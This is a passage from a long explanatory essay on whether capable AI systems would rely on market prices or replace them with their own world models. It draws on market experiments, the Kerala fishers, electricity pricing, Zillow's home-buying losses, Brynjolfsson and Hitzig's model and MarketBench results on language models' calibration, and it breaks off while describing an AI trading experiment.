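For example, suppose there are twice as many sellers as buyers, every seller has a cost of 50, and every buyer values the good at 150. Competition among sellers should push the price down to 50. Random programs would trade at prices scattered between 50 and 150, so their average price would be above 50. Yet once every buyer has bought, efficiency is 100%, because the total gain from trade is the same whichever sellers supply them and whatever the buyers pay.

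This matters for the Hayekian reply because the price has to inform people who weren't there when traders set it. A motor factory that saw a price of 100 on the screen might pay for a redesign to save a material worth only 50. High efficiency among a market's traders does not ensure that its prices are good guides for anyone else.

With a small amount of learning, trading programs can produce prices much like those that people produce. When Cliff and Bruten gave random traders an elementary form of machine learning, their prices came significantly closer to the human ones. Gjerstad and Shachat describe another program that uses the offers other traders have accepted or refused to estimate how likely each price is to succeed, then chooses the price with the highest expected profit. The median standard deviation with these programs was 1.74, almost the same as with people. The program's estimate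 is a world model, but it covers only how other traders react to a price.

### Efficient groups and successful traders

An efficiency of 99% describes the performance of the whole group. In Smith's first market, suppose the buyer holding the $3.25 card trades with the seller holding the $0.75 card. Their combined gain is $2.50 whether the price is $0.80 or $3.20, but the buyer gets $2.45 of it at the lower price and only $0.05 at the higher one. Efficiency is the same in both cases, so a trader could bargain very badly without lowering it.

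Gode and Sunder's programs therefore show that a market can work without excellent agents, but not that an agent can excel with no knowledge of the world. List's data from the convention support this distinction, because more experienced traders earned more than others in markets that were already efficient.

There is better evidence that programs with only local knowledge and a market interface can outperform people. Cliff's *ZIP60* reports that simple learning programs called ZIP traders did so in double auctions where the two traded against each other, in experiments run by Das and colleagues in 2001. A ZIP trader has its own values or costs and the prices in the auction, but no information about the people it trades against. This would be stronger evidence against the claim that capable AI must model the whole world if the auction had been connected to that world. The traders' values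 and costs were fixed and the sessions were short, so information from outside the room would not have helped.

Real markets are connected to each other, and Ladley cites work by Bosch-Domenech and Sunder in which efficiency dropped once random traders could take part in several linked markets. In *The Hayek hypothesis and long run competitive equilibrium*, Shachat and Zhang (2012) let people make long-run investment decisions as well as trade. Prices settled quickly in the short run, but the long-run equilibrium took longer to reach and was less robust. The investment decisions showed very limited rationality, though repeating them eventually produced high efficiency. An AI buyer deciding whether to pay for a new winding design faces a long-run investment decision of this kind.

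### How much private information gets into the price

Each number on Smith's cards mattered only to the person who held it, whereas information about next year's copper supply changes what copper is worth to everybody.

Page and Siemroth (2021) estimated how much public and private information prices incorporated in 664 experimental markets with human traders, drawn from five studies. Prices incorporated almost all of the public information, which every trader had, but less than half of the private information, which only some traders had. This summary of their results comes from Galanis (2026), *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, which reports an experiment with language models as traders.

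To put this in terms of copper, suppose the price is $10,000 a tonne. A public report then makes next year's copper worth $500 more, and a private study held by a few traders makes it worth another $500. The report would raise the price to about $10,500, but the study would add less than $250. Everybody who relies on the price would underestimate copper's value by more than $250 a tonne, and anyone with the study could profit from the difference. Grossman and Stiglitz had proved that prices cannot reflect all private information if gathering it is costly, and these experiments suggest that the missing share can be large.

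The result only partly supports the Hayekian reply. A buyer who relies on the price misses much relevant information, but that information is private, so a broad model built from public text would lack it too. Reading every newspaper would add little if the price already reflects what they report. This argument is limited because experimenters give traders public information in a form that is easy to use, whereas real news needs interpretation. A system that worked out the consequences of a mining law before anyone else would in effect have private information, although it had read only public documents.

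Galanis cites supporting evidence from a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of field prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Bossaerts and colleagues identified the informed traders from their behavior alone. These traders were a small minority, but only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn, and markets that included them produced better forecasts. So people who rely on the price depend on a few traders who know more.

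Prices can also reflect things other than information. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved the prices in 817 prediction markets, and Galanis reports that some of the effect remained after 60 days. Ladley describes a common laboratory pattern in which an asset's true value falls steadily as it pays dividends, while its price rises far above that value and then crashes. Smith also finds that people do worse in asset trading than rational analysis predicts, although they match its predictions in ordinary supply-and-demand markets. In his early markets, nobody could buy in order to resell. The laboratory evidence is therefore more encouraging for an agent that buys what it will use, like the factory's buyer, than for one that trades copper for profit.

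### Sardines and mobile phones

*The Digital Provide* (Robert Jensen, 2007) studies Kerala, on India's southwest coast, where mobile phones arrived in a way that resembled an experiment. Fishers there land sardines at beach markets that open for a few hours in the early morning. Sardines spoil quickly, and a boat rarely has time or fuel to visit a second beach. Before phones, crews at sea could not know the day's price at any beach, so nearly all sold at their home beach. One morning in January 1997, eleven fishers at one beach dumped their catch for lack of buyers, while 27 buyers at two other beaches within 15 kilometres were about to leave without any fish.

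Phone companies put up towers in one region in early 1997, a second in mid-1998 and a third in 2000. Jensen had surveyors collect weekly data from 300 fishing boats and fifteen markets from 1996 to 2001, so he could compare each region before and after it got towers, and with regions that had no service yet. These comparisons separate the effect of phones from changes in weather or demand that affected the whole coast.

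The results were large:

- Price differences between beaches shrank. The standard deviation of prices across markets on a given day fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less.
- Waste, previously 5–8% of the catch, almost disappeared.
- Fishers' profits rose by about 8% on average. Boats without phones gained too, roughly half as much as boats with them, because fewer boats now crowded into the same beach.
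- The price buyers paid fell by about 4%, and Jensen estimates that their benefit from buying sardines (what the fish was worth to them beyond what they paid) rose by 6%.

The crews needed very little new information. Each crew already knew the sea, its boat and its fuel costs. While it could still choose where to land, it lacked only the going price at a few beaches within reach. It didn't need to know why one beach was short of fish, because the reason would not have changed where the boat should go. The study is one of the closest to a direct measurement of what Hayek described.

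The lesson for AI planners holds under particular conditions. Crews chose among a handful of beaches, the fish were nearly uniform, and the price could hardly change before the boat arrived. Jensen compared crews that had prices with crews that had none. Nobody had a model of the whole fishery, so the study doesn't show how much more a crew with such a model would have earned. But once price differences had shrunk so far, such a model could have added less to earnings.

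### Electricity and the model behind the price

In some markets, such as electricity in much of the United States, prices are useful to everyone, but somebody has to compute them from a model of the whole system. Fred Schweppe and colleagues set out the theory in *Spot Pricing of Electricity* (1988), and grid operators in Texas, California and the mid-Atlantic states now calculate a separate price for each of thousands of locations, typically every five minutes.

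Prices are separate because power lines have limited capacity and nobody chooses the route that power takes. Suppose plant A can generate power at $20 a megawatt-hour and plant B at $40, and a city needs 180 megawatts. Three identical lines connect A, B and the city in a triangle. Two thirds of each plant's output flows along its direct line to the city, and one third flows the long way round. The line from A to the city can carry only 100 megawatts.

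If A supplied everything, that line would have to carry 120 megawatts. The cheapest safe plan is for A to produce 120 megawatts and B 60, which puts 80 + 20 = 100 megawatts on the line, its limit. The price per megawatt-hour is $20 at A, $40 at B, and $60 in the city. The city's price is higher than either plant's generating cost because supplying it with one more megawatt without overloading the line requires B to produce two more and A one fewer, which costs 2 × $40 − $20 = $60.

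Neither plant needs to do this arithmetic. Plant B compares the price at its own location with its own costs. Because its costs here are flat, it breaks even at any output, so the operator also has to tell it how much to produce. If its costs rose with output, the price alone would be enough. The operator does the arithmetic for both plants, and to do it must know every line, every limit, every plant's offer and how much power each place will use.

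Even the operator's model covers only a small part of the world. If a war drives up the price of gas, the gas plants raise their offers, and the operator needs to know only the offers. Central planning works here partly because electricity is uniform, the physics is known, and plant owners supply the local knowledge in a form the software can use.

Plant owners don't always have reason to report their costs honestly. In the example, the operator must take at least 60 megawatts from B at any price, because A cannot serve the city alone without overloading the line. If B worked this out, it could ask for $400. Grid operators therefore check for plants in this position and replace their offers with estimates of their costs. An AI system running plant B could do its job well using the local price, but it would have a motive to learn about the network, and a rule keeps it from profiting from that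 knowledge. Software doing the operator's job needs a model of the whole network from the start.

Prices also have to reach the people who can respond to them. In his Nobel lecture, Smith blames much of California's electricity crisis on a design that freed wholesale prices but fixed what households paid, so consumers saw no sign when power became scarce at peak times. He estimates that the distributors lost $15 billion. In an experiment by Smith, Rassenti and Wilson, five people sold power to computerized buyers that accepted any market price, and prices were volatile and far above the competitive level. When four human buyers could bid strategically and cut up to 16% of peak demand, prices came close to the competitive level and hardly fluctuated.

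### Houses bought by algorithm

Prices are hard to rely on for houses, because no two houses are the same and each sells only once every several years. From the mid-2010s, companies such as Opendoor, and later the property website Zillow, used software to make quick cash offers for American homes, which they then resold. They had vast records of sale prices but knew much less about details such as a smell in the basement or noise from the neighbors.

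*Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2020) studied the trades of companies that buy and resell houses. The companies sold quickly and earned a spread of about 5%. A simple statistical formula based on a house's recorded features explained most of the variation in the prices they paid. The companies kept mainly to places where houses sell easily and such formulas make small errors.

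The study's explanation is *adverse selection*, which occurs when the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous. If houses look identical in the records, but half are worth $320,000 and half $280,000, a company that offers everyone $300,000 has the average exactly right. Owners of the better houses decline and sell elsewhere, owners of the worse ones accept, and the company loses $20,000 on every purchase. Sellers who badly want a fast sale will take less, which softens the effect and is how such a company can earn money at all.

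Zillow's home-buying business failed in 2021. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, and in November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the homes it held by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

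Zillow's problem was only partly a lack of local knowledge, such as the smell of a basement. It also needed to know what a house would sell for some months later, and no futures market quotes that price for a particular address. The copper redesign also depended on future prices. Opendoor, which stayed in the business, lost $1.4 billion in 2022, when higher interest rates cooled the housing market. Better local knowledge would not have helped either company predict national prices.

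The episode is still good evidence that an algorithm with market prices and a great deal of data can lack local knowledge, and that the owner on the spot will profit from the gap. It is weaker evidence about present AI systems. The software of 2021 made its estimates largely from structured records, whereas a newer system could study a video of every room, question the seller, or hire an inspector. Those steps take time, though, and the companies were selling speed. Using a model of the market, Buchak and colleagues also found that more accurate pricing would still leave the companies limited room to grow, because a house that is slow to sell is expensive to hold however well its owner understands it.

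## Whether capable AI would keep using prices or replace them with its own models

Zillow and Opendoor priced houses with their own software, but they still bought and sold them in a market. Much of what happens inside a company, however, involves no market. When the motor factory's assembly line needs coils, a manager tells somebody to fetch them without quoting a price.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies coordinate people through instructions if prices do it so well. He answered that using a market also has costs, because somebody has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this with a single long-term contract, under which an employee follows instructions within agreed limits. But managers make more mistakes as they direct more people and materials, so a firm stops growing when one more task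 costs as much to organize inside as to buy outside.

Suppose the factory can buy coils or wind them itself, and the only difference in cost is staff time. Finding and chasing suppliers takes $300 of staff time a week and supervising a winding department takes $200, so the factory winds its own. Software that cuts supervision to $100 strengthens the case for winding. But if the same software also cuts the cost of dealing with suppliers to $50, the factory should close the department and buy coils. Coase made this point about the telephone, which, like AI, reduces both costs and could make firms larger or smaller depending on which it reduced more.

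### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that very capable AI will mostly favor planning over prices. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each party can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. The parties divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. So a manager's reward for extra effort depends partly on what she could produce without headquarters, which depends on whether she owns the café.

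Two symbols describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the coordination multiplier. It is how many times more an extra hour of effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. It is at least 1.
- α (alpha) is local autonomy. It is the share of her effort's value that a manager could still realize with her own café but without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $100 when she and headquarters run her café. If λ is 1.5, the hour is worth $150 when headquarters controls both cafés, and if α is 0.2, it is worth $20 when she runs hers alone. The two managers and headquarters can join in six orders. In three of them, the manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can do alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. Her reward for joining last is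 the same whoever owns the cafés, so the table leaves it out.

| Who owns the cafés | Reward for joining headquarters | Reward for working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | $100 ÷ 6 = $16.67 | $20 ÷ 2 = $10.00 | $26.67 |
| Headquarters, and only the manager can hold her local knowledge | $100 ÷ 6 = $16.67 | $0 | $16.67 |
| Headquarters, and the local knowledge can move | $150 ÷ 6 = $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |

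The middle row is Hayek's case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as an asset that only the manager can own, and assume that a café is useless without it. If a headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on board, it can't use the second café and gets nothing from coordination. Taking the café away from the manager therefore weakens her incentive without strengthening anyone else's, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

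They then suppose that AI makes the knowledge transferable. For example, software can learn heuristics from transcripts of skilled workers, and Walmart's analysts can learn from sales records what a shopkeeper once knew about a customer's taste in ice cream. Headquarters can now own both the café and the knowledge, as in the last row. The manager works harder under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

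With α at 0.2 the threshold is 1.6, so a λ of 1.5 is too low, and the manager would work harder as an owner. Central ownership could still be better overall, because headquarters also makes an effort and always has stronger incentives when it owns the cafés. Its extra effort may outweigh the effort the managers stop making. The condition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for central ownership to be better.

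Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI can also move knowledge the other way, from headquarters to the managers. An AI system that handled a café's marketing and supply contracts would presumably raise α too. At an α of 0.5, λ would have to exceed 2.5. As with the telephone in Coase's example, AI has opposing effects, and the model can't settle which is larger.

### How many cafés headquarters can follow

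Even if all the knowledge can move, somebody has to take it in. In a second version of the model there are N local units and headquarters can process only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to win if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process five cafés, N/K is 2 and the threshold is about 2.49. The threshold falls to 1.24 if headquarters can process all ten, and rises to 6.2 if it can process only two. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since a model can read thousands of pages at once and look up the rest.

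The threshold is so high at low capacity because the formula compares owning all ten cafés with owning none. If headquarters owns a café but can't follow it, that café's manager gets nothing from joining. A real company could own the five cafés it can follow and leave the other five to their managers. By the same arithmetic, the threshold for each café it owned would be 1.24, and a λ of 1.5 would be enough. So more processing capacity would probably move the boundary of the firm a few units at a time, much as Coase described, instead of bringing a whole industry under one owner at once.

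The model also contains no market prices. The parties bargain with one another no matter who owns the cafés, and ownership only changes how hard they work. The model can show when a firm gains by absorbing its franchisees, but it is little help in judging whether a planner could do without the price of flour.

### Cookies, satellites and market share

The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes mostly from American retailing and mostly predates modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran software at headquarters that forecast each store's customers and prescribed when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. From 1991 its Retail Link system generated restocking orders for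 each store, and central managers chose what each store would carry.

Retailing as a whole became more concentrated over the same decades. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

These figures measure who makes the sales, not who makes the decisions. A giant chain could leave its store managers free to choose their stock. Chains also grow for many reasons other than information technology, including cheap imports and private equity. The closest evidence is a finding by Brynjolfsson and other colleagues that firms investing more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. But firms may also buy more computers because they expect to grow. None of this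 isolates the effect of AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI then centralize their decisions.

The Walmart case also shows where planning stopped. Headquarters planned the shelves of every store, but it negotiated with the manufacturers. Through Retail Link, Walmart also gave suppliers live sales data, from which a soap maker could learn more than from the price of soap. Walmart thus added data to its market dealings with manufacturers without taking over their factories.

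### Delay, rare cases and unforeseen events

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider what might keep control local. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to decide for itself, and on Earth trading programs sit near the exchange because milliseconds matter. Rare cases are another obstacle to central control, because software trained on past records handles common situations well but can fail in unusual ones. Radiologists who know the uncommon diseases therefore remain valuable. No contract can list everything that might happen, so an agent on the spot may need the authority to act on unforeseen events. Laws or preferences may also require a human judge or pilot.

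They expect most of these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy. That seems plausible for rare cases, which AI systems keep getting better at handling, but less plausible for delay, because the speed of light limits how far it can be reduced.

Local control by AI, however, would differ from local control by people, because the agent on the spot could be a copy of the system at headquarters. It would lack the latest news from elsewhere but have the same general knowledge, so decentralized control would not imply narrow world models. A copy may also not need the incentive that ownership gives a café manager. If software works equally hard whoever owns the café, α drops out of the condition, and any λ above 1 favors the center.

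### The dispute over planning in 2026

People have often hoped that computers would make it possible to run an economy from one office. Oskar Lange, who had argued for market socialism in the 1930s, later described the market as a pre-electronic computing device. The Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national planning network in 1962, and Chile's socialist government built a small version with telex machines in the early 1970s, before the coup of 1973 ended the project. The International Monetary Fund's magazine, F&D (2025), points out that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. The collapse is weaker evidence against computer planning than it looks, because the Soviet authorities balked at the cost of Glushkov's network and never built it, according to Cosmos Institute's essay on AI and central planning.

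In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, revived the idea. In an extract published by INDEP, a network of people who favor democratic planning, in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he writes that a planned socialist economy was "never remotely realistic — until now". He mainly argues that AI could go beyond prices by predicting who wants or can produce what, and at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise". As evidence, he cites how well online algorithms already predict people's preferences.

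The best point on Sandbu's side is that a price is only a summary, and someone with the details can sometimes do better. For example, no single price would have led exactly one of the two casting plants to open, but anyone who knew both plants' costs could have picked one. Prices in laboratory markets also left out more than half of traders' private information, which leaves room for a better predictor to improve on them.

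The economist Craig Pirrong replied on his blog, Streetwise Professor, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He thinks that even the vast data AI can collect are a small fraction of what efficient decisions require. An algorithm may predict which car somebody would buy, but how much leisure that person would give up for a better car is private and may change daily. Production is just as hard to observe, because machines break and workers learn better ways to use them without writing them down. He also points out that firms already struggle to learn what their own employees know, and design pay and accounting systems partly to draw it out.

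His claim that AI can't keep up because it is tied to its training data is less convincing, since current systems can also read today's news and a company's messages.

Sandbu wants AI to learn about preferences and technology from the prices of vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong's strongest objection is that those transactions never occur if AI allocates the resources. Suppose a planner uses ten years of copper sales to estimate how much each factory needs, then abolishes the copper market. The next year a wire mill discovers an alloy that uses half as much copper. In a market, the mill would buy less, and the sales figures would reflect the change. Under the plan, the mill receives its usual quota and has a reason to stay quiet, since spare copper may be useful later. The planner could find out what the mill knows by offering it a choice between its copper and a larger quota of something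 else, but that offer would effectively be a price.

This objection applies to a planner that has replaced the market, but not to an AI that buys or trades in a working market, because that AI can keep learning from everyone else's transactions.

### Facts that nobody could have computed

The dispute depends on whether the knowledge a planner lacks already exists and could be collected and analyzed, or whether people create it only by trading. More computing helps only in the first case.

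Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. A Cosmos Institute essay argues that no amount of survey data would have revealed the demand, since people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed. The launch then changed how people listened to music, and what competitors and component makers did.

But the essay also mentions that Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. He was right, and most of Sony drew the wrong conclusion from facts they could also have seen. In that sense, at least part of the demand was uncomputed. A system that reasoned better than Sony's researchers might have agreed with Morita, but it still could not have known what the product would sell for three years later, because that depended on habits nobody had formed yet.

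Other facts exist but are out of reach. *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024) gives the example of predicting in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. It attributes the difficulty to inadequate data rather than randomness, since an enormous number of factors decide such outcomes. In practice this is much like the case where the fact doesn't exist yet, because either way somebody has to release the record to find out.

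An AI planner could run trials too. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension investor, grants this and asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, millions of people make those choices separately with their own money. Sony went ahead with the Walkman although most of the company opposed it. Under a single planner, the majority's forecast might have decided the matter for the whole country. A planner could set money aside for ideas it considers bad, but it would have to guess how much. The writer Evgeny Morozov takes up the same issue from the left. The announcement of his London lecture, STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), says the debate shifted long ago from calculation to creativity and experimentation.

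If some economic facts come into being only through trade, top performance can't depend on a model that already contains them. This also counts against the argument that capable AI must model the whole world. Instead, an agent benefits from quickly trying things and noticing the results.

Cosmos Institute's other arguments are easier to answer. Its essay describes a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and speech that something is wrong but couldn't list the cues. The essay admits that self-driving cars have mastered a skill that philosophers once gave as an example of knowledge nobody could write down, but argues that reading people is a different kind of task and that any data about the meeting already reflect somebody's decision about what to record. The point about data is fair for a spreadsheet but weaker for a system that watches the whole meeting and asks its own questions.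 The essay concedes that future systems might overcome all its objections, and puts the burden of proof on those who expect this.

### One summary in place of another

Henry Farrell, who had objected that prices destroy knowledge, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi question the contrast between limited prices and all-seeing AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that prices, official statistics and AI models are all *coarse-grainings*, simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated situation and discard the rest. An AI model that replaced a price would also lose information, though not the same information.

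They use the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade to illustrate what such a loss can do. Buyers needed standard grades to order wheat without inspecting it. The grades were crude, and the owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with bad until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt somebody was stealing from them but had trouble explaining how.

Farrell and Shalizi give AI more credit than Pirrong does. Large organizations often hold information that the people who could use it don't know about. The contents of a filing cabinet in a Nebraska field office may explain some statistics in Florida, and a language model can connect the two once they are in digital form. They cite Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on this point and call the possibility "potentially extraordinary". But they expect such a system to be a "cockeyed synopticon", which gives a distorted view of the whole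 organization. One reason is that developers train statistical models to do well on average, at the expense of unusual cases, and a model's output may not show that a case is unusual.

Another reason is that people change their behavior in response to the data collected about them. Officials in Chinese provinces have manipulated economic statistics because their superiors judge them by the numbers. If the superiors relied on AI summaries instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to write internal documents with the AI reader in mind.

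The essay doesn't measure how large these losses are or whether they shrink as models improve, so it can't show that an AI summary would be worse than a price. Its argument about goals doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much of one was worth how much of the other. Prices settle such questions imperfectly, by letting people spend what money they have. Without prices, somebody has to decide, however good the planner's model of the world is.

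If Farrell and Shalizi are right, a capable system has good reason to use both prices and its own summaries. The price of copper, for example, reflects things that traders know but never write down, while the system's reading of the news includes details that the price leaves out.

### Prices that are harder to read

Widespread use of AI could also change the prices themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) considers a future of *asymmetric understanding*, in which AI agents understand people better than people understand the agents. His example is a move AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which professional commentators first took for a mistake.

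People learn from a price by working backward to what other traders must know. If the price of copper jumps and the traders are people who watch mines and interest rates, the likely explanations are familiar. This step fails when the traders are programs whose reasons nobody can put into human concepts, even though the price may reflect the programs' information. Brunnermeier accepts that AI makes information cheaper to gather. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research makes prices more informative to everyone, but the model assumes that uninformed traders know exactly how other people's information affects the price, an assumption Brunnermeier drops.

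A price taker that needs copper only for this week's production can pay the price without interpreting it. But the motor factory's redesign gains $3,000 if a building boom keeps copper expensive all year and loses $750 if a three-month strike caused the price jump. If the two causes are equally common, a buyer that can't tell them apart should redesign, for an average gain of $1,125. Redesigning only in booms would raise the average gain to $1,500, so knowing the cause is worth $375.

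Now suppose that trading programs cause half of all jumps, for reasons no outsider can work out, and that these jumps reverse after a month. Booms and strikes cause a quarter each. The redesign loses about $1,583 when programs caused the jump, and about $229 on average. The buyer that can't tell the causes apart should now do nothing and earn nothing. The buyer that can tell them apart would still redesign in booms, for an average gain of $750. Knowing the cause is now worth twice as much, and the most useful knowledge is about the other traders.

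Brunnermeier expects that relying on prices would become less attractive in this scenario, and that some people would leave the market or move to trading venues that exclude AI. He treats it as an adverse scenario to prepare for, calls his policy ideas speculative, and thinks AI's advantages in finance likely outweigh its risks.

The economist Raghuram Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, is unsure that the change would be so great. He asks whether people on both sides of a trade won't have AI, in which case one side's AI could help it understand the other side. He also doubts that people are so much easier to explain than software, and notes that finance already requires capital and collateral to handle behavior it can't explain.

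Both sides of a trade may also use the same AI. Daron Acemoglu, writing on Project Syndicate in 2023, worried that a large share of humanity might get its information from one model. Hayek's mechanism relies on many people each knowing something different. If a thousand buyers all ask the same system about next year's copper supply, the price reflects a single opinion, and an agent that relies on the price learns less from it.

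### Needing a wider model and gaining from one

If the factory spends $5 million a year on copper, the $750 that the buyer gains by knowing the cause is 0.015% of the bill. The buyer can do its job well without a wider model, but when reasoning costs less than that $750, even so small a gain is worth having. A market could therefore fill with agents that know a great deal about the world, although prices would have let each of them do its job knowing much less.

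A system needs a broad model when it takes over work that prices were doing. A headquarters that plans for ten cafés has to keep track of all ten, and a grid operator has to know every line in the network. A planner that replaced the copper market would have to keep track of every mill and factory that uses copper, without the sales records that now show what they want. How much an AI system must know therefore depends partly on which job people give it.

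The coordination multiplier, λ, is a rough guide to where people would have a capable AI plan several operations together. A copper mine and a motor factory on different continents gain little from joint scheduling, so λ between them is close to 1, and even a very capable system has reason to keep buying copper at the market price. For plants that share a furnace or a power line, λ may be large, in which case a company gains by putting one planner in charge of them all. That planner's model has to cover all the plants, but it can still take the price of copper from the market.

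## Trials of AI agents in markets

A planner that takes the price of copper from the market still has to buy the copper. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models on market tasks such as bidding for programming jobs, trading on private information, haggling over secondhand bicycles and running shops. Reading a price is only a small part of this work. An agent also has to know its own costs and abilities, and if it runs a business, it has to manage stock for months and deal with suppliers and customers who may try to cheat it.

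### Bidding for work

Suppose the motor factory has a bug in its ordering software, and a repair is worth $10. Two AI agents could attempt it. The cheap one costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time. The expensive one costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time. Always using the cheap agent gains the factory $4 on average. Always using the expensive one, or running both at once, gains it $5.

The factory can do better by paying only for success, if each agent can correctly predict whether it will succeed. The cheap agent then takes every job it can do, the expensive one takes the jobs that only it can do, and nobody spends money on jobs that neither can do. If the bids just cover costs and the agents' successes are independent, the average gain rises to $7.30.

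*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a model of this kind to explain why people might coordinate AI agents through a market. The extra gain comes entirely from each agent's local knowledge of its own chances on the job at hand. An agent that knows only its average success rate adds little by bidding, because the factory can look up averages too.

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models have this knowledge. They took 93 tasks from a well-known collection of real bugs in open-source Python software, and six models that companies had released in the second half of 2025. Each model read a description of the bug and estimated its chance of fixing it in one attempt. It also estimated how many tokens the attempt would use. (Tokens are the fragments of text in which companies measure and bill a model's work.)

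| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

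The models' success rates all lay between 75% and 81%, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. The models therefore had poor *calibration*, which is the agreement between an agent's stated chance of success and its actual success rate. Fradkin and Krishnan compared the forecasts with a rule that assigns every task the average success rate as its probability of success. Only the two Claude models did better than the rule.

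The models were much worse at predicting their costs. Fradkin and Krishnan report a median estimate of 2% of actual use. That figure looks too low, because their numbers for individual models imply estimates of between 3% and 67%, and a rerun gave a median of 19%. Even at 19%, the models typically used about five times as much as they predicted, and a business that priced its work on such estimates would lose money.

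To see what such errors cost, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated what each model should bid if it earned money only by succeeding and paid a $2 penalty for failing. With a token cost of 10 cents and an 80% chance of success, a model breaks even at 62.5 cents, because its expected payment is then 50 cents, which covers the tokens and an expected penalty of 40 cents. The buyer's highest acceptable price was a random amount up to $1, and the model got the job at that price if its bid was lower. At that token cost, a model whose estimated chance of success is below 70% has to bid more than $1 to break even, so it never gets any work.

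GPT-5.2 could do four fifths of the tasks, but its confidence was so low that it won only 5.4% of its auctions. It earned 0.6 cents a task, and would have earned 38.5 cents with perfect predictions of which tasks it could do. Gemini, the overconfident model, won 84.6% of its auctions and earned 30.3 cents a task out of a possible 39.1. Overconfidence was profitable in this test partly because each model bid alone against a random price, so an overconfident model could not take work from a rival that would have done it better.

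Fradkin and Krishnan then showed each model its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how far it had underestimated its tokens. The average stated chance of success rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual 79%. But the average profit slipped from 8.5 to 8.2 cents a task, and the models still earned about 23 cents less than they would have with full information. An agent can learn from its record how good it is overall. The factory in the example gained because the agents knew which particular jobs they could do, which is harder to learn from a record.

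The six models also bid against each other for 50 of the tasks, and if one failed a task, another could try it. They solved 29 tasks this way, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made every attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the bidding with a central planner, GPT-5.2-pro, which read the task descriptions and assigned the work in a single request. The models solved 27 tasks under the planner. They solved 23 in a rerun of the market, mainly because Gemini bid aggressively, won more work and did it badly. The planner's score falls between the market's two scores, so these results can't show whether bidding or planning is better. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work, so the tools mattered more than the method of assigning tasks.

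### Working out what other traders know

The bidders in MarketBench had no reason to interpret prices. A trader who treats a price as evidence has to reason about the people who moved it, and Galanis tested how well language models can do this.

In his markets, three AI traders deal in a contract that pays £1 if a company's profits pass a million. Whether it pays depends on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country were high. Each trader knows some of these facts, and together they know enough to tell whether the contract will pay. They take turns trading with an automatic market maker, which raises the price when they buy and lowers it when they sell. A trader who wants to make the most profit on the current turn should trade until the price equals their estimate of the chance that the contract pays.

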